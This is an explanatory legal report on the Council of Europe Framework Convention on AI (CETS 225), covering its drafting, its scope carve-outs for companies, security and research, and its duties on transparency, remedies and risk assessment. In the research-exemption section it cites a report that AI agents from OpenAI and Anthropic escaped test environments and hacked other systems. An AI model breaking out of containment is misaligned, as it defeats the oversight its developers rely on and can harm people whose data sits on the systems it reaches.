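# The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225): what it requires

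## How the treaty was negotiated and what it covers (2019 to 2024)

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the three values that its full title names, with stricter obligations for their own use of AI than for companies' use. The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, founded in 1949 and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers (the members' foreign ministers or their deputies), adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe may also join.

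A state that signs the treaty takes on its duties only after the state has ratified it, meaning formally consented to it, and the treaty has entered into force. The state is then called a Party. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, so the treaty was not in force.

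### From a feasibility study to closed drafting

In May 2019, the Committee of Ministers asked for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry out the study, which came out in December 2020. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that CAHAI's study set out a choice between an ordinary convention, which would impose concrete obligations and give rights to individuals, and a framework convention, which would state broad principles and leave each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. CAHAI saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed rules for AI might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to bind themselves.

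CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a treaty, and in 2022 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over to negotiate it. The explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty as a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation, lists the participants. They were the 46 member states, the European Union and eleven states that the report describes as non-European: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

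The observers were not allowed into every meeting. Euractiv (2023), in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*, reported that the US government had asked for, and got, drafting sessions open only to potential signatories. In interviews for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute, officials later defended the arrangement, saying that it saved time and that positions had been leaking (Hoxtell, 2025). Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national legislators, complained in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the final compromise on scope reached the full committee with no time for meaningful debate.

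The secrecy also makes motives hard to establish. Stoyanova found that the public papers of the ten plenary meetings don't reveal the positions of individual states. Evidence of who wanted what therefore comes mostly from leaks to journalists and from Hoxtell's interviews, after the negotiations, with former negotiators, who had some interest in how they came across.

### The aim and the definition

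Article 1 sets out the treaty's aim: whatever people do over an AI system's lifecycle should be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). The lifecycle covers everything anyone does with a system from its design to its retirement, including data collection, testing, supply and day-to-day operation. According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted existing human rights to hold when AI is involved and did not intend to create new ones.

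Article 1 requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to the treaty, so a state whose laws already do this need not pass new ones. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is, which each Party assesses for itself. A Party may rely on general laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination, as well as on rules written for AI.

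Article 2 bases its definition of an AI system on the one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had revised on 8 November 2023. The term means a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which may influence a physical or virtual environment. The drafters treated inference as the feature that separates these systems from simpler software that executes rules written entirely by people. They took the OECD's wording so that countries would use the same terms. A Party may specify the definition further in its own law, provided that it does not narrow the treaty's scope. The EU's 2024 AI Act has a closely matching definition.

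### Public authorities and companies

Article 3, the most disputed provision of the negotiation, sets out how much of the treaty applies to whom. The treaty covers only activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each Party must apply it to such activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Under the explanatory report, public authorities range from supranational bodies to municipalities and include private persons who exercise official powers. The same rule covers contractors and private providers of public services.

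A Party must also "address risks and impacts" from AI used by all other private actors, in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and must file a declaration saying how it will do so. It can either apply to these actors the substantive duties in Chapters II to VI, on matters such as transparency, remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". A Party may change its declaration at any time, but it may not use this clause to cut back its other international obligations on human rights.

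The treaty applies in full when a city hires a firm to run a model that decides who gets welfare benefits. If a bank uses much the same model to decide who gets a loan, the treaty requires the state to address the risk. According to the explanatory report, merely acknowledging the risk is not enough, but the state can use administrative or even voluntary measures, without new legislation.

That split was close to what the United States had sought. From the start, American officials said they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including use by contractors. Hoxtell attributes this position to domestic law, since Congress was still debating its approach and the Biden administration could act only through existing powers, chiefly over federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the position, and Euractiv and the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI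 Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) report that Israel did too. According to Akin, the same group had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The January 2024 plenary ended in stalemate. American trade associations also lobbied against binding rules for companies. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter urging the US Secretary of State not to support such rules.

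The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. This matched the AI Act, which binds both public and private bodies. Commission officials had slowed the talks until they received a formal mandate in November 2022. EU governments were less firm, and according to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain and several others valued wide membership more than an ambitious text. They had less need for the treaty to cover companies because the AI Act would bind companies on their markets anyway.

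The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 still contained three competing versions of the clause:

- Option A applied the treaty to all activities with the potential to interfere with the protected values, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and had each Party take "appropriate steps" in respect of private entities.
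- Option C covered everyone on paper, but Parties would only have had to address the risks from private entities "progressively".

The final clause follows the structure of Option B and uses the verb "address" from Option C, without "progressively". The declaration comes instead from a mid-2023 proposal by the US delegation, obtained by Euractiv, that a Party "may" declare how far the treaty would apply beyond its own use of AI. Under the adopted text, every Party "shall" make a declaration, a change that Hoxtell credits to the Commission.

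Hoxtell's conclusion that the American opt-in model prevailed is right for Chapters II to VI, which a Party may decline to apply to companies. It does not hold for the whole clause, because every Party must address the risks and state which approach it has chosen.

Critics thought the remaining duty was far too weak. In an open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, civil society groups warned that leaving companies out would hand them "a blank check". Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, defended the negotiators' approach, arguing that the treaty had to be binding but flexible enough for states to fit its obligations into their own legal systems. Campaigners replied, in a letter to the US Secretary of State quoted by Ævarsdóttir, that a country with a domestic legal problem could take an exception for itself and leave the safeguards intact for everyone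 else. This is a good argument, and the opt-out model would have worked much like this. But it was politically weak because the US government would have had to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty, which it was keen to avoid.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, objected on slightly different grounds, although its staff sat in the EU's delegation. In a statement of 11 March 2024, it predicted that such general and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply the treaty in divergent ways. It added that a treaty limited to the public sector would contradict the CAI's mandate, which called for an instrument "of a transversal character", and it regretted the lack of outright prohibitions. Here too, the justification was flexibility: the explanatory report describes the treaty's principles as deliberately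 general, so that states can apply them in varied and fast-changing circumstances. That does not answer the objection about divergence, which is to be expected when each Party chooses its own measures.

The Committee of Ministers had asked the Parliamentary Assembly for its opinion on the treaty. The Assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report called the difference "a significant loophole" and urged every member state to declare that it would apply the treaty's chapters to companies in full. It also accepted that the drafters needed flexibility to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions. Ævarsdóttir proposed no amendment on companies because she thought it unrealistic to renegotiate the compromise.

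The loophole may be smaller than it looks for Council of Europe members, because the European Court of Human Rights already requires them to protect people against abuses by private actors, and Article 3 forbids a Party to derogate from such duties. The negotiators loosened the clause for states like the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, over which the court has no jurisdiction. All four signed, as did the United Kingdom, but none of the five had ratified by October 2026.

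### The declarations of Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Only three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration on private actors by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The others may still make one when they ratify.

Norway's declaration is the simplest. When it signed in September 2024, it declared in one sentence that it "shall apply" the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. The Parliamentary Assembly's committee had asked every member to do this.

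When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it chose "other appropriate measures", one of the two options in Article 3, but its declaration names no measures and otherwise repeats the article's wording. The treaty does not clearly require more. According to the explanatory report, however, the declaration is meant to provide legal certainty and transparency, so it ought to name at least one measure.

When the EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, it declared, like Norway, that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. It will do so by implementing the AI Act, though other EU law "may also apply". The declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. Formally, this is full application, but the protection people get against companies under the treaty will depend heavily on what the AI Act requires and when its provisions start to apply.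 EU legislators can change both without amending the declaration. Norway's commitment is not tied to a specific law, which makes it broader and also harder to check.

### National security and defence

Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. A Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to the protection of its national security interests, so a government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. National defence is outside the treaty's scope. The drafters took the defence wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

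The explanatory report interprets the national security exclusion narrowly. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. It also covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security. The treaty does not specify who decides whether such interests are at stake, but presumably the government concerned will make the initial decision.

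The December 2023 draft offered four versions of the security clause. Three referred to "essential" national security interests and allowed an exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law, including human rights law. One of these three, Option C, also required the activities to be necessary. The fourth version would have protected any measures a Party itself judged necessary, consistent with its international obligations. The adopted text omits "essential", has no necessity test, and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The last change may be the most important, because under "if" a surveillance programme that broke human rights law would arguably have lost its exemption and been covered by the treaty. That argument is harder to make under the adopted wording. Hoxtell counts the human rights language as a victory for civil society, but the December options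 already contained it in firmer form.

If Hoxtell's interviewees are right, the two main negotiators reversed roles on this clause. US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses. They reasoned that a state such as China could then not join without accepting limits on its security services, and that democracies should not excuse themselves on security grounds either. The Commission could not agree because EU governments had given it no mandate to include national security in the treaty. They had insisted during the AI Act talks that national security was their own affair. The public drafts do not attribute the options to states, so this account cannot be checked against them, but the part about the mandate is consistent with the AI Act's national security exemption.

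The objections on national security and defence were sharper than those on companies. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict certain rights for national security, under conditions, but does not exclude security from its scope. Ævarsdóttir made the same argument about defence. Her committee proposed deleting the separate exclusion for defence and including a single clause letting a Party restrict the AI treaty's application where necessary for security or defence. The proposal was not adopted. Article 3 in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text agreed in March, is in substance the Article 3 that ministers adopted in May.

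The defenders' argument that a flexible clause let more states join is weaker for the security exemption. All 46 Council of Europe members already accept human rights scrutiny of their security services, so differences between their legal systems do not explain why they needed the exemption. The division of powers within the EU is a better explanation. The treaty also requires little openness in return. Parties must report on how they address the risks from companies, but Ævarsdóttir noted that the security exemption carries no reporting duty.

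### Research on unreleased systems

The last exclusion covers research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". This exclusion stops applying once testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had wanted the treaty to cover research from the earliest stage, so that nobody could build a harmful system without scrutiny. Governments resisted because they feared stifling innovation, and they argued that the risks arise when people use a system. Hoxtell describes this dispute as minor compared with those over companies and security.

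The final text limits the research exemption to unreleased systems. This is stricter than even Option A in the December 2023 draft, the most demanding version for companies, which exempted research whether or not the system was already on the market. According to the explanatory report, once a developer makes a system available, its earlier design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. A developer who expects to release a system therefore cannot safely ignore the treaty while building it, at least in a country that applies the relevant chapters to companies.

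The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, wrote that the European Commission had reportedly asked the two American AI developers how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The treaty was not in force, so this report applies Article 3 to these cases only hypothetically. If a company had already released the system, the exemption would not apply. If it had not, the company could argue that it had designed a closed test and that the escape was an accident. But the clause does not mention intent, and the potential for interference is enough to lose the exemption. A test from which an agent can reach live systems holding people's personal data probably meets that condition. Even then, the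 treaty would place no direct obligations on the companies. A Party would have to address the risk by the route it had chosen in its declaration, and the United States had signed without making one. The EU's declaration relies on the AI Act, but The Next Web noted that some lawyers think a research exemption in that law also excludes such testing.

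## Principles, transparency and remedies in the text adopted in May 2024

The substantive duties in Chapters II to VI range from broad commitments on human rights and democracy to fairly specific rules on what an authority must record about an AI system and tell the people affected. A Party has these duties for its own authorities' use of AI and, if it so declares, for companies' use.

### Human rights and democracy

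Article 4 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its obligations to protect human rights. The article refers to the international and domestic law that already binds the Party rather than listing rights, so its content varies by country. According to the explanatory report, a Party must review its existing laws and institutions and make sure that they are sufficient and effective for AI. It cannot use domestic law to justify breaching international obligations.

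The drafters call this an obligation of result, meaning that a Party may choose its methods as long as the outcome conforms to human rights law. Stoyanova finds the label confusing because a state does not breach human rights law every time someone comes to harm. A breach depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk and could reasonably have done more to prevent the harm. She infers that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be.

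The first draft, from June 2022, was stricter with governments than the adopted text. It would have required public bodies to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether the use was necessary and proportionate. Human rights law applies these tests to any interference with a right. A revised draft of January 2023 applied similar tests only where a system substantially informed an official decision, and the July 2023 draft dropped them.

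The first paragraph of Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The second paragraph covers public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report gives as examples cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and measures against disinformation. According to the report, the article does not change existing standards on free expression, such as those on political advertising.

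Article 5 is one of the places where the treaty adds most to human rights law, which mainly deals with harm to identifiable people. Many fabricated videos released before an election might damage the vote without giving any one voter a strong case. Ævarsdóttir's committee counted the protection of democracy and the rule of law as a significant benefit of the treaty. The committee also wanted Article 5 to name free and fair elections, but they appear only in the explanatory report, which lists them among the things Parties "may wish" to focus on.

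### How the verbs differ in force

The treaty does not define its verbs, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of their ordinary meaning.

| Wording | Where it appears | What a Party owes |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Article 15(1), procedural safeguards | Safeguards that exist and work |
| "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Articles 4, 8, 9, 11 and 14 | New or existing measures capable of achieving the result |
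| "with a view to ensuring", "aimed at" | Article 10, equality | Measures directed at the goal |
| "seek to ensure" | Articles 5(1), 15(2) and 19 | A genuine attempt |
| "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Article 12, reliability | Some encouragement, with wide discretion over its form |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Article 13, safe innovation | Probably nothing that another Party could enforce |

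Article 15(1) requires a Party to ensure safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", which are largely safeguards it already owes. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is newer and more specific to AI, but it is weaker, because a Party need only "seek to ensure" that people are told.

The phrase "adopt or maintain" gives governments further discretion over how to comply. According to the explanatory report, the measures can be new or existing, and can take the form of guidance, circulars, court rulings, internal procedures or other measures without binding force. A government could therefore try to meet many of these duties with a circular to its agencies. The circular would still have to achieve what the article requires, so one that agencies routinely ignored should not count as a measure "to ensure" that result.

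### The principles other than transparency

Chapter III sets out seven principles, which each Party must implement "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The drafters explain that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" and that they should have control over how AI affects their lives.

CAHAI's feasibility study argued from human dignity that people should in principle be able to refuse to deal with an AI system, and to refuse its decisions where these could significantly affect their lives. The July 2023 draft still included a right to know that one was interacting with AI and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead, but the adopted text contains neither. Stoyanova thinks Article 7 could still support a right to refuse AI in some contexts, though the explanatory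 report does not mention one.

Under Article 9, a Party must ensure accountability for AI's adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can do this through civil or criminal liability, or through administrative procedures for contesting decisions. The drafters wanted people to be able to trace a decision to a specific person or organisation but did not prescribe a liability rule for AI.

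Article 10 covers discrimination and, in its second paragraph, inequality more broadly. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) points out that it is the only principle to mention gender equality explicitly, and that the remedies cover gender-based harm only by implication. Negotiators strengthened the second paragraph, although they generally weakened the rest of the text. The 2023 drafts "called upon" Parties to adopt special measures against inequalities, whereas in the final version each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming them. According to the explanatory report, the inequalities covered include structural and historical ones. Each Party acts in line with its existing obligations, so it has considerable freedom in choosing the measures.

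Article 11 protects privacy and personal data, mostly by referring to other laws. The explanatory report mentions the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Convention 108+ gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account. Stoyanova observes that the AI treaty is much less specific.

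Article 12 calls for measures to "promote" reliability, and these could include requirements on quality and security. The drafters expected this to be done largely through technical standards. Critics of relying on standards object that it hands rule-making to private or unrepresentative bodies. The explanatory report partly answers this objection by acknowledging that standards may not be enough and that people may also need clear information on whether developers have followed them.

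Article 13 encourages governments to enable controlled environments for testing AI, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The drafters reasoned that some risks can be dealt with effectively only at the design stage. Because the article only encourages such environments, it would be hard to argue that a Party breached it by not setting up a sandbox.

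### Transparency and oversight

Article 8, a single sentence, obliges each Party to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements adapted to the context and the risks, including requirements for identifying AI-generated content. Nearly all further detail comes from the non-binding explanatory report.

The explanatory report describes transparency as making a system's decision-making and general operation understandable to the "appropriate" people who build or run it and, where necessary, to others with a stake in it. Information for them could include:

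- the system's purpose, known limitations and main design choices
- its underlying models or algorithms, training methods and quality checks
- the origin of its data and how its developers used and protected personal data

Most of this is optional, since the drafters wrote that transparency "could" or "may" involve it. They wrote more firmly that the people affected "should" learn what types and level of automation an organisation uses to make consequential decisions, and what the risks are. They also noted that disclosure could help copyright holders enforce their rights.

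The clause on AI-generated content entered the text in December 2023. A Party must have some requirement for identifying such content, but it can choose the method. The explanatory report suggests labels and watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in a system's output), subject to their availability, their proven effectiveness and the type of content. For example, a Party could reasonably require a visible label on synthetic video but ask for less on short texts if no reliable watermark existed for them.

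The drafters treat explainability as part of transparency, although the treaty does not use the word. They define it as the capacity to give sufficiently understandable explanations of why a system produced a particular output, and they consider it especially important in healthcare, finance, immigration, border services and criminal justice. An explanation might list the factors the system takes into account. The explanatory report distinguishes explainability from interpretability, which is the ability to understand how a system reaches its outputs. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that her income and missed payments counted against her without being able to show how the model combined them.

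Technical feasibility limits both transparency and oversight. The explanatory report acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot readily trace the exact path to an output, so transparency is a matter of degree. The feasibility study had proposed that authorities should at least be able to audit a system if nobody could explain its output. Article 8 has no such rule, although the explanatory report lists audits among the possible forms of oversight. This is a weakness, because the systems that are hardest to explain may be the ones that most need an outside check.

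Trade secrets, privacy, national security and the rights of third parties can also justify withholding information. None of these has automatic priority, and each Party must strike "a proper balance" without altering the underlying human rights law. A company might therefore keep its source code confidential, but confidentiality would be a poor reason for refusing to tell someone which facts counted against them.

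Oversight under Article 8 can include audits, codes of practice, certification and the work of data protection or equality bodies, as well as having a person check a system's output. The explanatory report only "encourages" Parties to provide for effective human oversight, and it describes whistleblower protection as "one option, in some cases". Ævarsdóttir's committee had proposed a separate article requiring such protection, but the final text does not contain that article.

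### Remedies and procedural safeguards

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI, but only to the extent that a Party's international obligations already require remedies and in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. Its second paragraph is more specific. A Party must have measures to ensure three things:

- **Documentation.** Someone must document relevant information about systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights", and about their use. Authorised bodies must receive it, and affected people must be able to get it "where appropriate and applicable".
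- **Information for a challenge.** The information must be sufficient for affected people to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself.
- **Complaints.** People must have an effective possibility to complain to competent authorities.

Article 15(1) also requires each Party to ensure effective procedural safeguards where a system "significantly impacts upon" human rights. The explanatory report gives the example of human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, reviewers should have the training and authority they need, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

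Article 15(2) covers notifying people that they are interacting with an AI system. The drafters expected it to apply to chatbots on government websites, but not where the use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some police work. It covers only people who interact directly with a system, not those whom a system assesses in the background.

The words "significantly" and "substantially" limit these duties, but the treaty defines neither. The explanatory report leaves each Party to decide whether a system's effect on human rights is significant and when AI has substantially informed a decision. The first threshold concerns how serious the effect on rights is, and the second how much the system contributed to the decision. The complaints clause contains neither threshold, so on its wording a person should also be able to complain about a lesser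 effect, although the explanatory report could support a narrower reading.

Stoyanova objects that the word "significantly" creates two tiers of harm. Human rights law requires a remedy for both minor and serious violations, although the procedure may be less thorough for minor ones. This is a sound criticism of the drafting, but the threshold should have limited practical effect. Article 21 preserves all existing rights, so a Party cannot use the threshold to remove a remedy it already owes. It can only withhold the additional information about AI in less serious cases.

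### An example: a cut in benefits

Suppose a city in a country bound by the treaty uses an AI system to look for benefit fraud. The system compares a woman's claim with past cases and flags it as suspicious. A caseworker spends ten minutes reviewing the flag and her file, then halves her payment. The letter she receives mentions irregularities but not the system.

The city is a public authority, so the treaty applies in full, and the explanatory report lists welfare benefits among the uses that could harm rights. She first has to find out that the city used AI, and the notice duty does not help her because she never interacted with the system. Ævarsdóttir's committee had remarked that the treaty could have been clearer about governments' duty to tell citizens when they use AI in administrative processes that lead to binding decisions. Her best argument, under Article 14, is that a letter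 that doesn't mention the system can hardly give her enough information to contest a decision based on its flag.

She would then have to meet the thresholds. Halving a poor household's income is clearly serious, but she would also have to show that the cut affects a human right, such as social security, privacy or freedom from discrimination. Her country's laws and treaties determine which of these rights she can rely on.

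"Substantially informed" leaves more room for dispute. The city could say that the flag only led the caseworker to review her file sooner, and that the caseworker decided on the evidence. One country might accept this whenever an official signs the decision, while another might ask whether the official would have cut the payment without the flag. The second test is better because the drafters warn of automation bias, people's tendency to place unjustified trust in a machine's output, and checking only for a signature would not detect it.

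If she meets both thresholds, she could ask what main factors led to the flag, what data about her the system used, and how much the flag counted. She probably could not get the source code. She could also complain, but the country may rely on an existing tribunal or ombudsman instead of creating a new body. It is less certain that she could get a fresh decision from a different official. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted Article 15 to mention human review, and Article 14 or the explanatory report to mention judicial review, but the adopted articles mention neither. The first draft of the treaty would have given her a right to the relevant records and to human review.

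All these requests would depend on national law. The EDPS (2024), the EU's data protection supervisor, understood that the treaty would not be self-executing, meaning people could not rely on it directly in national courts. If her country had no law or procedure giving effect to Article 14, the country would be in breach of the treaty, but she might have no law to rely on against the city.

### Articles 17 to 22

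Parties must implement the treaty without discrimination (Article 17) and take due account of the specific needs of children and people with disabilities (Article 18). They must seek to ensure, "as appropriate", public consultation on important questions about AI (Article 19), and must encourage digital skills, including expert skills for those who assess AI's risks (Article 20). Article 21 preserves existing rights, and Article 22 allows a Party to give more protection than the treaty requires. None of these articles deals with health or the environment. The preamble mentions both, but Ævarsdóttir's committee had wanted a separate principle to protect them.

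### The dispute over what the treaty adds

Critics argue that the treaty has little substance because its wording is general and its drafters decided, as the explanatory report records, to create no new human rights or human rights obligations. The EDPS warned that the draft's generality would undermine legal certainty and the treaty's added value. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, argued in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that imprecise obligations would be hard to enforce. The feasibility study had recommended spelling out what existing rights mean when AI is involved, and Stoyanova concludes that Article 4 fails to do this.

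Supporters have often defended the treaty's existence more than its wording. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that when ministers adopted it, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said that it "will ensure that Artificial Intelligence upholds people's rights". The verbs in the treaty are much weaker than that. When the European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU conclude the treaty, it argued more modestly that the treaty would foster a common international approach and provide a framework for cooperation.

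The better defence is that the convention creates new duties for states. The explanatory report says it creates no new rights for individuals, but its commentary on Article 14 refers to "the specific new obligations in this Article". A country whose agencies kept no records of a high-impact system, or gave people no way to complain about it, would be in breach. The duty of notice is a weaker example because a Party only has to try to meet it. A clear breach of Article 7 or Article 12 is much harder to describe, so the critics are largely right about the general principles, but they underrate the duties on information and complaints.

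These treaty duties would add more in countries without comparable rules than in the EU. The EU's AI Act already requires organisations, under certain conditions, to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, and EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions.

The general principles could also gain force through the European Court of Human Rights. Stoyanova notes that the court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. When she wrote, it had not yet decided a case about harm from AI, so the principles could influence its first judgments. Such influence is plausible but uncertain, and it would not help people in countries outside the court's jurisdiction.

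*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that had negotiated or signed the treaty acquired no obligation from it aimed at general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). The treaty's duties concern the effects of AI systems on people and institutions, whatever the capabilities of the underlying model, so drafting them more precisely would not have created such an obligation.

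Even ECNL came to support ratification. In a 2025 submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, described in ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, it urged the government to ratify the treaty promptly and to adopt a broader domestic framework for AI. The two requests complement each other because the treaty leaves most of the detail to national law.

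## Risk and impact management and national supervision

Article 16, the only article in Chapter V of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is about finding the dangers of AI systems before they harm people. Article 26 requires each Party to have national bodies that check whether it is meeting its obligations.

### The duties in Article 16

Article 16 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state bears this duty but can delegate the work to regulators or to the organisations that build and use the systems. Unlike Article 14, Article 16 has no significance threshold, so it also covers minor risks, although the measures for them can be light.

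Under the second paragraph, the measures must be graduated and differentiated, as appropriate, and must:

- take account of the system's context and intended use
- take account of how severe and how probable its impacts are
- consider, where appropriate, the views of interested groups, in particular people whose rights the system may affect
- apply repeatedly throughout the system's lifecycle
- include monitoring for risks and harm
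- include documentation of the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and the approach to managing them
- require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes

The words "where appropriate" qualify consultation and testing but not monitoring or documentation. A Party could reasonably let a town hall introduce a tool that sorts incoming email without formal tests, but it would still need some record of why the risk was low.

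According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, assessors should consider how long a harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it, and they can also count the system's expected benefits. Testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system. The report is rather loose on consultation: assessors should consider affected people's perspective "to the extent practicable", and the relevant stakeholders include outside technical experts and civil society. The treaty itself singles out the people whose rights are at stake, so it would be a poor reading of the report for a government to consult a specialist in discrimination and never speak to anyone the system might discriminate against.

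The third paragraph deals with harm that has already happened. A Party must have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are adequately addressed, and it "should" document them and use what it learns to improve its risk management. This wording is weaker than the second paragraph's, but a Party must still keep records because the second paragraph already requires documentation of actual impacts.

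A Party can implement these requirements through risk classes, duties on operators, or both. With risk classes, a legislature or regulator makes the main judgement once for a whole category of uses. With duties on operators, the organisations responsible for each system assess it themselves. The Party may limit those duties to certain categories of system and adjust them for companies with less capacity to comply. The explanatory report accepts either approach alone, but risk classes alone would be hard to reconcile with the second paragraph, because someone still has to monitor individual systems. For example, classing school admissions as high-risk does not show whether one city's system has started to go wrong.

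According to the explanatory report, Article 16 is meant to ensure "a uniform approach" to assessing risk, but Parties are also best placed to make their own regulatory choices. Countries will therefore probably follow similar steps but sometimes reach different conclusions about the same system.

### Moratoria and bans

Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. It does not itself ban any use. For example, a government that considers live facial recognition at demonstrations incompatible with these values must consider a ban or a moratorium (a temporary halt), but may choose strict limits instead. If it considers the use compatible, paragraph 4 requires nothing more.

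The drafters thought a Party should consider a ban only where a use of AI poses an unacceptable risk, and that it might first check whether other measures could reduce that risk. They also wanted Parties to review their bans, either to lift them once the risk has fallen or to act on newly identified practices. They stressed the importance of consulting the public.

The EDPS had regretted the lack of outright prohibitions, and Article 16(4) is a weak substitute. It has some force when combined with Article 4, which requires AI activities to be consistent with a Party's human rights obligations. A government that had declared a use incompatible with human rights could hardly then fail to act on it, but this also gives governments a reason to avoid reaching that conclusion in public.

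### The origins of HUDERIA

The treaty does not prescribe a method for assessing risk. The Council of Europe has published one, HUDERIA, which governments and companies may use. CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, commissioned the original proposal for HUDERIA from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The institute submitted it in September 2021 and published it in early 2022.

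Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed a long questionnaire that would automatically generate a report on a system's risks. Some answers would have triggered an instruction to stop, for instance if a team could not show that its system had a legal basis. The team would also have scored each possible harm by adding three numbers:

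*risk index = gravity (1 to 4) + number of people affected (0.5 to 2) + likelihood (1 to 4)*

Gravity scores ranged from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm. The score for people affected ranged from 0.5 for up to 10,000 people to 2 for more than a million, so it counted for less than gravity or likelihood. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. In the proposal's sample report, discrimination scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, a moderate risk.

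Such scores can look more exact than they are. Leslie and colleagues say that a serious harm that is likely to occur, from a system affecting up to 10,000 people, is high-risk, but their formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. They acknowledge that the results can be coarse, and intend them only as a provisional guide to how much further work a system needs.

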